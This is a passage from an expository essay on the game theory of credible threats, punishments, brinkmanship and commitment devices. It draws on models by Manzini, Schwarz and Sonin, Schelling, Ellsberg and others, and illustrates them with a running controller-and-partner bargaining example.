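The controller should choose the shortest punishment that deters the partner. If the partner would gain 100 by cheating, three periods are enough, and an honest partner would lose another 101 in a permanent shutdown for no benefit. The controller also prefers short punishments because it loses 20 in every period of a stoppage. The relationship is worth 484 to the controller with two-period suspensions and 438 with the grim trigger.

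These limits depend heavily on the assumption that the controller always detects cheating. If the controller detected cheating only half the time, the grim trigger would deter gains of up to about 140, and the two-period suspension would deter gains of up to about 35.

Some real strikes may be punishments of this kind. Ozkardas and Rusinowska cite a 1999 model by James Robinson in which strikes help enforce a labour contract. In this model, strikes actually occur in equilibrium when the parties can observe each other only imperfectly.

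### When both sides want to cancel the punishment

If the threat works, the partner never cheats, so every alarm is false. The controller can work this out, but it still has to punish an innocent partner, because a partner that expected forgiveness would cheat.

Whether the controller carries out a punishment depends on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. Suppose that if it skipped one punishment, the partner would expect no more and would cheat in every period. The controller would then carry out a two-period suspension if it lost at least about 5 from each act of cheating. It would carry out a permanent shutdown only if it lost at least 20 from each act, because with smaller losses it would earn more from a cheating partner than from the replacement.

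The parties can also renegotiate. When an alarm goes off under the grim trigger, a shutdown would leave the controller with 300 and the partner with nothing, while a fresh start would be worth 438 to the controller and 345 to the partner. Both would rather cancel the punishment, and a partner that expects this has no reason to fear it. The grim trigger is therefore not renegotiation-proof under one common definition, which requires that the parties never reach a point where both would rather switch to a different continuation of the same equilibrium.

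An irreversible switch prevents renegotiation only after the controller has thrown it, so the parties can still make a deal just before. If the controller has only announced that a suspension will be permanent, the two sides can cancel it at any time.

The two sides can also renegotiate a two-period suspension, though they have less to gain from cancelling it. One remedy is a punishment that benefits the controller. Suppose that for two periods after an alarm, the partner keeps working and hands over the full 100. It complies because refusing would only restart the two periods. It earns nothing in those periods, as in a suspension, so the relationship is still worth 461 to it and the threat still deters gains of up to 75.

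No output is lost, and the relationship is now worth 539 to the controller, which does not want to cancel the punishment. But the controller also gains 50 in every period of punishment, so it would profit from raising false alarms. If the controller decides whether the partner has cheated, a suspension that costs the controller 20 a period may be more trustworthy.

Among the bargaining equilibria described above, agreements that share out the full 100 pass the test at the start of any period, because the partner would never trade the old terms for the controller's best equilibrium, and the controller would never trade that equilibrium for the old terms. The three-period delay fails, since both parties would rather settle on 60 and 40 at once. Even the alternating plan is vulnerable after a refusal, when both would gain by skipping the suspension and still settling on 73.7 in the next period.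 But if the partner could count on that, the controller's threat would be much weaker.

It is uncertain whether people will reliably find the outcome that both prefer. In a model with simultaneous offers, Deckel found equilibria that were better for both players than any outcome that passed a stricter test called stability. Deckel took this as a reason to doubt the practice of focusing on equilibria that everyone prefers, and cited research on renegotiation-proofness as an example of this practice.

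A punishment can also break down without an agreement to cancel it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) studies groups that decide by consensus, such as the countries that jointly govern Antarctica. In one version of the model, two members take turns making proposals. If a proposal passes, the proposer gains x and the other member loses x. The other member can veto the proposal, but loses c by doing so. If either member departs from the agreed pattern, the two are supposed to pass only empty proposals from then on, which are worth nothing to either.

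This threat lets proposers demand more than c. If each proposer demands x, a member that always lets proposals pass loses x now, gains x on its own turn, and continues to alternate, for a total discounted loss of x/(1 + δ). It will accept that loss rather than lose c by vetoing and end the cooperation, if x is at most c(1 + δ). With c = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, each member can demand up to 0.9.

The punishment fails if proposers are free to propose anything. Suppose it has begun, and a member proposes 0.5 instead of the empty proposal. The other member would lose 0.5 by vetoing this and would not change what happens later, so the proposal passes. The proposer therefore has no reason to make an empty proposal, and the threat that supported 0.9 is no longer credible. The members can still cooperate, but in the equilibrium that van Elteren and Kleshnina describe for this case, each demands only 0.5.

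In the running example, a partner facing an endless stoppage could likewise offer the controller 40 a period to restart work. The controller would rather take 40 than keep earning 30, if refusing would not improve its future. To keep the threat credible, the parties would have to rule out such offers. In van Elteren and Kleshnina's model, allowing only the original demand and the empty proposal is enough. Setting a minimum size for proposals, or a charge for departing from the prescribed one, can also work under some conditions.

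The second version lets the relationship recover. During a punishment, members are supposed to veto demanding proposals, but letting one pass gives a 65 per cent chance of restoring normal relations. The more members value the future, the more tempting it is to let one pass. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threat is credible only if the chance of another round is between about 22 and 34 per cent. Below that range, the future is worth too little to restrain anyone, and above it, members would rather restore relations than punish.

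In the strike model, by contrast, patience makes the threat more credible. The models differ because a union that fails to strike loses its chance of a raise, whereas a member that fails to veto may get its old relationship back. A controller that wants its partner to believe its threats of suspension should therefore avoid arrangements that let it restore good relations just by leaving an offence unpunished.

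van Elteren and Kleshnina also let pairs of simple learning programs play this second version. The programs often reached agreement even when their rules left one of them a profitable way to depart, partly because they rarely tested what would happen if they did. When the researchers restarted trained pairs in the middle of a punishment, most kept their rules. Among those that changed, the commonest change was to stop vetoing demanding proposals during a punishment.

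## Permanent harm inflicted in parts or risked by chance

A costly permanent shutdown fails as a threat because it uses up everything the controller could threaten. The controller may do better by inflicting the harm in parts or only risking it. A manufacturer could scrap, one by one, the special tools it keeps at a supplier's factory, or pay its bills so late that the supplier might go bankrupt. Both the scrapping of a tool and a bankruptcy are permanent. But until the last tool is scrapped or the supplier goes bankrupt, the supplier still has something to lose, so the manufacturer can still threaten it.

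### Destroying the surplus a little at a time

Manzini, in *Strategic Bargaining with Destructive Power*, adds permanent damage to Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. A union and a firm are dividing the firm's profits, and neither receives anything until they agree. Whenever the firm refuses one of the union's offers, the union can destroy part of the profits before the firm makes its counter-offer. (It cannot do so after refusing an offer from the firm, but it would not want to, because it would be shrinking the sum it was about to divide.)

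In this example, the controller takes the union's role, the partner takes the firm's, and they have 100 to divide. Each strike leaves a fraction α of the surplus, so if α is 0.9, successive strikes would reduce it to 90, 81, 72.9 and so on.

Let x be the fraction of the remaining surplus that the controller gets when it proposes. When the partner proposes, it needs to offer only δx, because the controller would have to wait a period to claim x. A partner that refuses the controller's offer also waits a period, and by then the surplus has shrunk:

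1 − x = αδ(1 − δx), and therefore x = (1 − αδ)/(1 − αδ²).

With δ and α both at 0.9, the controller gets 0.70 of the surplus as the first proposer, compared with 0.53 if it could do no harm. The strikes have the same effect as making the partner more impatient. Rubinstein's formula gives the same 0.70 share to a proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 when the responder's is 0.81.

The controller must also want to strike when the partner refuses. If it strikes, it can expect 63 per cent of the remaining 90 in the next period, which is about 57. If it lets the refusal pass, the partner concludes that it will never strike, and the controller gets Rubinstein's 47 out of an undamaged 100. It therefore strikes. In general, the threat is credible if

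α ≥ 1/(δ(1 + δ)).

With δ at 0.9, α must be at least 0.585, so a credible strike can destroy at most 41.5 per cent of what is left.

| Part of the remaining surplus that each strike destroys (δ = 0.9) | Controller's share if the partner believes the threat | Would the controller strike? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.1 | Yes |
| 20% | 79.5 | Yes |
| 41.5% | 90 | Yes, but only just |
| 50% | 92.4 | No |
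| 100% | 100 | No |

The last row is a permanent shutdown of the whole relationship. It would frighten the partner most, but the controller would never carry it out. The best credible threat leaves the controller with a share equal to δ. If δ is below about 0.62, no strike of any size is credible, because the controller cares too little about the better terms a strike would bring.

Under Manzini's general condition, the strikes can destroy different proportions, but each must destroy no more than a discounted sum of the damage from all the later ones. A controller that has already done most of its damage therefore has little reason to continue.

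### Why a last strike spoils the threat

If the controller can strike only a fixed number of times, it will never make the last strike. The two sides would split whatever was left by Rubinstein's rule whether or not it struck, and striking would leave less to split. Threats of the earlier strikes then stop being credible one by one, working backwards from the last, as they do with a fixed number of costly suspensions.

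Fixed-size strikes fail for this reason too. If each destroyed 10 of the original 100, the tenth strike would leave nothing, so there would be a last strike. Proportional strikes avoid this problem because each one leaves nine tenths of the remaining surplus.

Few real threats can be divided without limit. A manufacturer with ten tools at the supplier's factory, for example, cannot scrap a tenth of the last one. The argument requires both sides to know which strike would be the last and to reason back from it through all the others, which becomes less plausible as the number of strikes grows. But a controller with only two or three large strikes can expect little help from Manzini's result.

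There is also an equilibrium without harm. If the partner never expects a strike, a single strike would only shrink the surplus, so the controller does not strike and gets 52.6. Manzini presents both outcomes as equilibria in Markov strategies, which depend only on how much surplus is left. The harmful one fits that description badly, because a skipped strike leaves the surplus unchanged, and the partner can stop fearing strikes only by remembering that the controller skipped one. As with the union's alternating strikes, the threat is credible because a party that once fails to act loses its better terms.

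If the parties can react to everything that has happened, any first-offer share between 52.6 and 70.1 can be an equilibrium outcome, and so can wasteful delay. With δ at 0.99 and α at 0.9, for example, they might make only offers that are sure to be rejected for ten periods, then agree on a share of about 56 to 91 for the controller, without any strikes.

In Manzini's model, an almost perfectly patient controller gets nearly the whole surplus, however small its strikes are. The controller's share does not rise steadily toward that limit. With α at 0.9, the threat becomes credible when δ reaches two thirds, and the controller's share is then 66.7. As δ rises to 0.76, the share falls slightly, to 65.8, because patience reduces the advantage of proposing first. It then rises to 70.1 when δ is 0.9 and 92.4 when δ is 0.99.

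But this limit holds the size of a strike fixed while the loss from waiting disappears. If the periods between offers get shorter, the controller may also have less time to do damage in each one. If δ and α both start at 0.9 and approach 1 together as the periods shorten, the controller's share tends to two thirds. The controller can take nearly everything only if it can destroy the surplus much faster than impatience reduces its value.

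In a 1996 working paper, *Bargaining with Surplus Destruction*, Busch, Shi and Wen modelled the damage differently, as an action that makes the surplus shrink faster after a disagreement. According to Manzini, the proportional case gives essentially the same division as their model, and a similar result for the best terms the destructive party can get.

### When both sides can destroy

Every strike in Manzini's model hurts the controller as well as the partner. Dasgupta and Maskin (2007), in *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, consider two parties that can each destroy the outcomes the other likes best. They point out that in earlier models, including Nash's game of threats, a party carried out its threat only if the talks failed for good. In practice, people often destroy things while still bargaining, as when a terrorist kills one of several hostages after a deadline passes.

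Their main example is a firm negotiating with its workers over pay and hours. If the workers stop maintaining the machines, the firm can no longer use long hours, and the agreements with the highest profits disappear. Agreements with short hours remain possible. Management can do the reverse by gradually adopting a technology that produces nothing unless people work a minimum number of hours. This removes the agreements that the workers like best and keeps the profitable ones possible.

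Dasgupta and Maskin represent the possible agreements as an area on a graph, in which each point gives a payoff to each player. On each turn, a player can delete a small area, up to a fixed size, and then proposes one of the remaining points. The other player either accepts or takes the next turn. If the players never agree, they get nothing, regardless of what they have deleted.

If the remaining area is a rectangle, its top right-hand corner gives both players the most they can get, so they agree on it. The player who moves just before that cuts away the last of the outcomes that favour the other player, to reach the best rectangle. Reasoning further back, both players can foresee which rectangle the deletions would end in, so they agree on its corner in the first round, after at most one small deletion.

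When both players can delete equally fast, the final rectangle is the one that requires them to destroy equal areas. Its outer corner is the point where a straight line from the origin that cuts the original area in half meets the outer edge.

In one example, the possible payoffs form an area with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Player 2 can get at most 1, but player 1 can get up to 2 if player 2 accepts less. On the sloping edge between (1, 1) and (2, 0), the payoffs add up to 2. Nash's rule maximises the product of the payoffs, so it selects (1, 1).

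To hold player 1 to a payoff of 1, player 2 would have to delete the whole triangle of outcomes that give player 1 more than 1, which has an area of 0.5. Player 1 would not have to delete anything, because no outcome gives player 2 more than 1. Player 1 can therefore hold out for more. Dasgupta and Maskin's solution is (1.25, 0.75), where each player would have to delete an area of about 0.28 to hold the other to that outcome. The line from the origin to this point divides the total area of 1.5 in half.

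The two rules disagree because Nash's does not depend on outcomes that nobody chooses. Removing the triangle would leave Nash's solution at (1, 1) but move the other solution from (1.25, 0.75) to (1, 1). If a player must spend time destroying the other's good outcomes, it matters how many there are. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore replace Nash's condition about unchosen options with the condition that deleting equal areas from the two players' favourite ends must not make either player better off. Together with Nash's other conditions, this again singles out the line that halves the area.

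A player is willing to carry out these threats at every stage, including the last, because it loses nothing by deleting outcomes that only the other player wanted. The controller, by contrast, loses 20 in each period of a shutdown. The game assumes that both players can delete the same amount at each turn. If player 1 could delete twice as much, the same reasoning would give about (1.35, 0.65).

When the parties can pay each other money, this rule gives the same result as Nash's. The possible gains from agreement then form a triangle, and the line that halves it meets the outer edge at the midpoint. If a dispute leaves the controller with 30 and the partner with nothing, both rules give the controller 65 of the 100 and the partner 35.

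### A small chance of a permanent shutdown

A controller that cannot inflict permanent harm in parts may still be able to impose a small chance of the whole harm. If it runs a 10 per cent risk of a permanent shutdown and the shutdown does not happen, it can run the same risk again. Even after ten such risks, there would be a 35 per cent chance that the relationship was still intact.

Schwarz and Sonin add a risk of war to their model of a strong country that collects payments from a weak one. At any moment, the strong country can take an action, visible to the weak one, that starts a war with probability p and otherwise lets the game continue as before. War would hurt both countries in this version, so a plain threat of war would earn the strong country nothing. According to their Proposition 5, the risky threat can support any rate of payment below what the weak country would lose in a war,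 if the strong country is willing to run the risk. In this equilibrium, the weak country pays and the strong one never has to take the risk.

The strong country is willing to risk war because the weak country never pays again once a missed payment has gone unpunished. If the strong country takes the risk and there is no war, the payments resume.

In the running example, suppose the controller demands 20 a period on top of its 50. After a refusal, it can run a risk p of a permanent shutdown, which would cost it 20 a period. With probability 1 − p, the relationship survives and it collects its extra 20. If it does nothing, it gets no extra payments. It will therefore run the risk if

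−20p + 20(1 − p) ≥ 0,

so p can be at most 0.5. (The formulas in the 2004 draft of Schwarz and Sonin's paper are inconsistent about which quantities are negative, but their explanation in words gives this condition.) A certain shutdown has a p of 1 and fails the test, which is the result for a costly threat that the controller can carry out only once.

The risk must also be large enough to make the partner pay. Suppose a payment of b is due in every period, and the controller runs its risk at the end of any period in which the partner has not paid. Skipping one payment saves the partner b, but with probability p the partner loses the 50 − b it would have kept in every later period. With δ at 0.9, those later amounts are worth 9(50 − b), so the partner pays if b is at most 9p(50 − b).

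| Extra payment demanded per period | Smallest risk that makes the partner pay | Largest risk the controller will run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 33% |
| 20 | 7% | 50% |
| 30 | 17% | 60% |
| 40 | 44% | 67% |
| 43 | 68% | 68% |

A controller that wants 20 can use any risk between about 7 and 50 per cent. It can extract up to 43 this way, although the partner would lose only 50 in a shutdown. A partner that refuses saves one payment but endangers everything it still has, and it faces the same demand in the next period. If payments fall due more often, each refusal saves less but the danger remains. With δ at 0.99, the controller can get 49.3, and in Schwarz and Sonin's continuous-time model, it can get any amount below 50.

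The controller has to be able to repeat the risk, or the argument about the last strike applies again. The partner also has to see that the controller has really taken the risk. A controller that could fake a 50 per cent risk would prefer to do so, and a partner that suspected this would stop paying.

This result shows only what is possible, because other equilibria exist. In one, the partner never pays and the controller never runs a risk. In others, the controller runs risks regularly. Schwarz and Sonin describe one in which the weak side pays half of what it would lose in a war, but stops for one month each year. At the end of that month, the strong side runs a risk of war, and the payments then resume. If the strong side ever failed to run the risk, it would never receive another payment. If the weak side failed to stop paying, it would have to pay nine tenths of its possible loss from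 then on. Neither side departs from the pattern, so a war that both could have avoided eventually becomes likely. Schwarz and Sonin suggest that the Irish Republican Army's occasional attacks and Britain's slow concessions fitted such a pattern, but they do not test this.

Their best illustration is Eon de Beaumont, known as the Chevalier d'Eon, an eighteenth-century French diplomat and blackmailer in London who had quarrelled with his ambassador. When he was ordered to resign and return to France, he threatened to reveal secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. He wanted money and permission to stay in England. The king's government did not take him seriously at first, because publishing the letters would have made d'Eon a hated traitor in both countries.

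D'Eon then published a pamphlet containing small pieces of the correspondence and vague hints about the rest. France let him stay and gave him an allowance. The pamphlet divided his threat by doing a little of the harm at once and by risking all of it, since British agents might have guessed that he had the letters and tried to steal them. It may also have worked by convincing the king that d'Eon was reckless enough to publish everything, an effect that the model leaves out.

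Schwarz and Sonin use the same distinction to explain why nuclear weapons have brought their owners less influence than many people expected in 1945. A country with a nuclear bomb can either destroy a city or leave it alone, while a country with a large conventional air force could do comparable damage over time and can threaten to inflict a little of it after each refusal.

### Schelling's contest in risk-taking

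The idea of threatening with a risk goes back to Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 wrote of "the threat that leaves something to chance". Pauly and McDermott retell his comparison with two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, and the other may give in before either slips.

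Brinkmanship means deliberately creating a shared risk of disaster to win a concession. Hwang (2025), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, quotes Schelling's summary: "The risk is intended, but not the disaster." In the bargaining models with a chance of breakdown, by contrast, every refusal carries a risk that neither party controls.

Either mountaineer can create a risk by dancing, whereas only the strong country can create one in Schwarz and Sonin's model. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) treats the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a game of chicken that unfolds over time. In chicken, each side wants the other to give way, and both suffer badly if neither does. The paper adds to earlier studies of the crisis by modelling brinkmanship as two-sided.

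In the standard account, the side that cares more about the outcome can tolerate more risk, and so it wins. Suppose, in the running example, that a single crisis will permanently settle the controller's demand for an extra 20. If the controller backs down, it gets 50 a period. If it stands firm, it gets 70 if the partner gives way and 30 if there is a shutdown, so it prefers to stand firm as long as the risk of a shutdown is below 50 per cent. The partner gets 30 if it gives way. If it stands firm, it keeps 50 if the controller backs down and gets nothing after a shutdown, so it will accept a risk of only up to 40 per cent and will give way first as the risk grows.

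If the controller demands 40, the comparison reverses. The controller would tolerate a 67 per cent risk, but the partner, who would have only 10 left after giving way, would tolerate 80 per cent. Both would tolerate the same risk at a demand of 30, so a controller in a single contest cannot expect to win more than 30.

Schwarz and Sonin's much higher limit of almost 50 depends on the partner gaining little by resisting. A partner that outlasts the controller in the single contest ends the demand permanently, whereas in Schwarz and Sonin's equilibrium it avoids only one payment. A controller that can keep repeating the same demand is therefore in a much stronger position than one that must accept the result of the first crisis.

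### Who makes the final choice?

The political scientist Robert Powell objected to Schelling's theory because launching a missile, unlike a mountaineer's slip, is a deliberate act. If leaders are rational and keep control of their weapons, they will never choose a nuclear war that would destroy their own country, however dangerous the crisis has become. Limited attacks will therefore remain limited, and nothing is left to chance. The target can ignore the danger unless there is an accident or someone acts irrationally.

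The objection also applies outside nuclear weapons. A manufacturer that has pushed its supplier close to bankruptcy by paying late can still pay its bills at the last moment, and a controller that would lose 200 in a permanent shutdown has a strong reason to do so. Late payment leaves something to chance only if the supplier might fail too suddenly to be rescued.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, Pauly and McDermott accept that leaders keep the final choice but argue that chance enters through how they make it. Even after an accident, a leader has to decide how to respond, and people under great stress may act against their own interest out of anger, fear, humiliation or a desire for revenge. Leaders also differ in how well they control these feelings, so neither side can be sure what the other will do, and this uncertainty makes the threat effective.

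Pauly and McDermott divide the sources of risk into three kinds. An accident may provoke a leader into overreacting. Leaders may lose control of themselves, or misjudge their opponent without noticing their own bias. They may also be unable to control others, such as the Soviet forces that shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba during the missile crisis without permission from Moscow. The opposing leader then has to guess whether such an act was deliberate, and may guess wrong.

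A leader's temper is a convincing reason for a target to be afraid. It fits the models less well, because in them the controller decides how large a risk to run. A controller that wants 20 needs a risk of between 7 and 50 per cent, and nobody can adjust a leader's temper that precisely. A humiliating threat may also anger the partner and make it less willing to pay, even when paying would be in its interest.

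### When added risk weakens the threat

In a model Powell published in 2015, a challenger uses military force to take territory and the defender can raise the risk of nuclear war. The more willing the defender is to raise the risk, the less force the challenger uses. More force always means more danger in this model, so it predicts that nuclear powers will fight with restraint.

In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram 2025), the risk comes instead from fighting a conventional war. Neither side would ever start a nuclear war on purpose, but one may break out by accident at any time during the fighting. The defender first chooses how strong an army to keep, which determines its probability p of winning the conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to attack, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give up the territory. Wars between evenly matched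 armies last longest, so they are the most likely to turn nuclear.

To deter an attack, the defender needs an army strong enough that the defender would rather fight than give up the territory and the challenger would rather have peace than war. Suppose each side values the territory at v and loses c per unit of time spent fighting, including the expected harm from a nuclear accident. If p is the defender's chance of winning and we choose the unit of time so that a war lasts about p(1 − p) on average, the defender is willing to fight when p is at least 1 − v/c, and the challenger stays away when p is at least v/c.

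Nuclear risk raises c for both sides, so the challenger is easier to deter and the defender is more reluctant to fight. The table shows the probability of winning the defender needs if conventional fighting costs 10 per unit of time and nuclear risk adds 1.

| Value of the territory to each side | Without nuclear risk | With nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 64% |
| 6 | 60% | 55% |

When the territory is worth only 4, the defender has difficulty making its resistance believable. The added risk makes this harder, so the defender needs a stronger army than before. When the territory is worth 6, the defender is clearly willing to fight, and the added risk helps by discouraging the challenger. Schram suggests that this is why the West relied on nuclear risk to protect West Germany, which mattered greatly to both sides, but avoided it in Vietnam.

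The same question arises for any controller that would lose from a shutdown. Extra danger frightens the partner, but it also makes the controller less willing to carry out the threat. In the example of a demand for 20, this starts above 50 per cent.

Schram's model also predicts that nuclear powers will sometimes use more force, to end a war before something goes wrong. The examples are the Soviet suppression of the Hungarian uprising in 1956 and India's actions in Kashmir in 2019. This prediction assumes that the danger grows the longer the fighting lasts. Schram acknowledges that a massive first attack might itself be more dangerous, and leaves that case to future research. The model does not apply to the Cuban missile crisis, where the nuclear risk arose without a war.

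### Why targets resist brinkmanship

Successful coercion through brinkmanship seems to be rare. Gleditsch, in a note on a book by Reiter, reports essentially no instances of it in the historical record. This conflicts with the usual reading of the Cuban missile crisis, in which Khrushchev withdrew the Soviet missiles because he was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the danger. Some successes may also be missing from the record, because a target that gives way before a crisis begins leaves little for historians to find. Even so, the record is poor for a strategy that could in theory extract almost everything the target has.

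Hwang explains brinkmanship without assuming that anyone is irrational. In this model, one party makes an offer in every period and the other accepts or vetoes it. If the offer is vetoed, both lose that period's gains, so the disaster is closer to a short suspension than to a permanent shutdown. The proposer does not know how little the other party would accept, and engages in brinkmanship by making a low offer that may be vetoed.

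Suppose a weak partner would accept 20 a period and a strong one would insist on 40, and the controller does not know which it faces. If the partner accepts less than 40 in the first period, the controller learns that the partner is weak and offers only 20 from then on. If the partner refuses, the controller thinks the partner is strong and, if it can afford 40, offers that much in every later period. Assume there is a 10 per cent chance that the controller can afford it.

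For a weak partner with δ at 0.9, this chance is worth 0.1 × 9 × 20, or 18. The first offer must therefore be at least 38 for even a weak partner to accept, and a strong one will refuse it anyway. If the chance that the controller can afford 40 were above about 11 per cent, the weak partner would also refuse any offer below 40. Partners refuse low offers because accepting would lead to worse ones, and the controller can rarely afford to compensate them for that loss.

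In Hwang's model, proposers who like risk make such offers, and more cautious ones avoid them. The other party can sometimes protect itself by setting a condition before the talks begin, as when a union refuses to negotiate until the employer has ruled out wage cuts. If it automatically rejects everything below a fixed threshold, the proposer can no longer learn from its answers how little it would have accepted. This helps only if the proposer can probably meet the threshold. Otherwise, the two sides may never agree.

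## Ways of making a costly threat believable

A controller that would lose 200 in a permanent shutdown has no reason to carry one out after the partner refuses, but it can try to give itself a reason beforehand. Schelling argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to retreat, provided the other side learns of it in time.

In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. If the buyer just says he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller can wait for him to give in. But the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

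Schelling compares commitment to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who could still have prevented an accident after the other party no longer could. A commitment leaves the other side with that last chance, as when an army burns the bridge behind it in plain view of the enemy.

### Agents, triggers and penalties

A controller can give the switch to an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time. If a board has authorised its agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, the agent cannot offer more. An agent's incentives may also differ from the controller's. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has to protect its reputation for later claims. A controller could likewise hire a manager who earns a bonus for carrying out threats and bears none of the cost of a shutdown. This fails if the controller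 can dismiss the manager or pay him to hold off, and with 200 at stake it could afford to pay him more than most bonuses would.

An automatic trigger can carry out a threat without an agent. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop forces the other driver to yield, if the other driver notices. The hard part is defining what sets off the trigger. Schelling advises tying a threat to visible acts and leaving as little room for judgement as possible, because after a refusal both sides will look for a reason not to go through with it. In 1950, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. The threat was unconvincing because the agency had not settled the basic amounts, so nobody could have checked later whether it had made the adjustments. "We will shut you down if you are uncooperative" has the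 same weakness, because a lack of cooperation is much harder to verify than a missed payment on a fixed date.

The controller can also stake a penalty, as the house buyer did. The penalty must be at least as large as its loss from carrying out the threat, which is 200 for a permanent shutdown and 20 for a one-period suspension. A stake of 150 would not make a threat of permanent shutdown believable, because the controller would rather forfeit 150 than lose 200.

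Slantchev distinguishes penalties of this kind, which a party pays only if it fails to carry out its threat, from costs that it pays whatever happens. Only the penalties give the party an added reason to carry out the threat. A controller that publicly burned 250 before the dispute might look determined, but after a refusal it would still prefer 50 a period to 30.

Schelling also noted that a contractual penalty can fail because the parties can renegotiate it. Suppose the controller has promised a bondholder 250 if it ever spares a partner that refuses, and the partner refuses anyway. The controller now prefers the shutdown, worth 300, to the old terms, worth 250 after the penalty. But the bondholder would receive nothing after a shutdown, so it should accept even 5 to cancel the bond, and the partner would be willing to pay that. A partner that foresees this can ignore the bond. To prevent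 this, the controller could choose a bondholder who is hard to reach, or spread the bond among so many people that nobody could negotiate with them all. Schelling imagined firms that specialised in such contracts and depended on a reputation for never renegotiating them.

### How likely must the threat be?

These devices may be enough even though they are rarely perfect. The economist Daniel Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture he gave in 1959, analyses threats as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. The threatener has to convince the victim that the probability of punishment is above the victim's critical risk, the level beyond which complying is better than resisting.

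If the controller demands 20 of the partner's 50, the critical risk is the same 40 per cent that the partner would tolerate in a contest of risk-taking. With p as the probability that the controller carries out the threat, the partner yields when

50(1 − p) < 30, or p > 0.4.

In general, the critical risk is the demand divided by the partner's loss from a shutdown. The table shows how the critical risk changes if the partner could earn 25 elsewhere, which halves its loss, or if a shutdown would also cost the partner another 50 a period in other business.

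| Extra amount demanded | Partner would lose 25 | Partner would lose 50 | Partner would lose 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| 20 | 80% | 40% | 20% |
| 30 | Never yields | 60% | 30% |
| 40 | Never yields | 80% | 40% |

For a demand of 20, an agent who would obey a shutdown order half the time is therefore reliable enough. Halving the demand halves the credibility the controller needs.

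Slate's (2013) account of Ellsberg's lecture describes a bank robbery in December 1958. An elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on the counter and gave the teller a note threatening to splash her with acid. The threat could work even if the teller thought an attack unlikely, because the money belonged to the bank and the injury would have been terrible. Her critical risk must therefore have been very low.

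Ellsberg lists four ways to raise the victim's estimate of p, the probability that the threat will be carried out. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational or, like Hitler, actually be irrational. But both sides' payoffs are matters of judgement, and Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art.

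The size of the demand can also affect the partner's estimate of the danger. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, finds that a larger demand can make a state seem more willing to fight, even if the state loses nothing by making it. A larger demand would then raise both the partner's critical risk and its estimate of the danger. This effect requires bargaining in which both sides share the benefit of avoiding conflict, so it does not help a controller that makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand.

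The calculation assumes that the partner weighs losses in proportion to their size. Prospect theory, a psychological account of choice under risk, holds that people often gamble to avoid a certain loss. If the partner does this, its threshold could be higher than 0.4. *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes* (2008) shows that under this theory a challenger's decision to threaten can depend on tiny differences in how it values the status quo, so an outsider who predicts the decision from estimated payoffs could easily be wrong.

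### Commitments that a party can revoke at a cost

A manager who has promised her board 80 units can still settle for 75, but her standing will suffer somewhat. Abhinay Muthoo modelled partial commitments of this kind in 1996. In his model, both parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for. If not, they negotiate, and a party that accepts less than it announced incurs a penalty for every unit it gave up.

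Suppose the parties use Nash's rule and production stops until they agree, so that the controller earns 30 in the meantime and the partner earns nothing. The controller demands C and the partner demands P, and each unit they retreat from these demands costs them c and p respectively. In equilibrium, the demands add up to 100, because otherwise one party could ask for more.

If the controller then raised its demand very slightly, Nash's rule would give it a gain over its 30 equal to the average of C − 30 and P(1 + c)/(1 + p). It therefore keeps to its demand only if C − 30 is at least as large as the second amount. The partner's condition is the same inequality in reverse, so both can hold only if

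(C − 30)/P = (1 + c)/(1 + p).

The surplus of 70 is thus shared in proportion to one plus each side's cost of retreat.

| Controller's cost per unit of retreat | Partner's cost per unit of retreat | Controller's share | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 | 35 |
| 1 | 0 | 76.7 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 86 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 65 | 35 |
| 1 | 3 | 53.3 | 46.7 |

A party gains when its own commitment becomes more costly to revoke and loses when the other side's does. Neither party incurs these costs in equilibrium. For example, in the second row, a controller that asked for 80 would get 77.5 under Nash's rule and lose 2.5 for retreating, leaving it with 75 instead of 76.7.

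A revocation cost attached to a threat helps only if it is large enough. A controller that has staked 150 on carrying out a permanent shutdown gains nothing, while one that has staked slightly over 200 can make the threat credible. When the cost is attached to a demand, every increase helps, because in this model the stoppage has already put pressure on both sides.

A limited power to commit can be worse than none. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader who must first choose a set of actions and can later act only within it. In one example, two competing firms decide how much to produce. Without any commitment, each would produce 5/11, and the leader would earn a profit of about 0.124 under the example's payoffs. But the leader must commit either to the set of outputs above 1/8 and up to 1/3 or to the set of all other outputs.

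If the leader chose the second set, her rival might expect her to produce only 1/8 and would then produce a lot. Her best reply would lie in the gap, and the closest amount she could choose would be 1/8, as the rival expected. To avoid this, she chooses the first set, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081. This cannot happen if the sets are unbroken intervals that do not overlap, or if the leader is free not to commit. A controller should therefore be wary of a contract that forces it to commit but offers only crude ways to do so.

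### When both sides bind themselves

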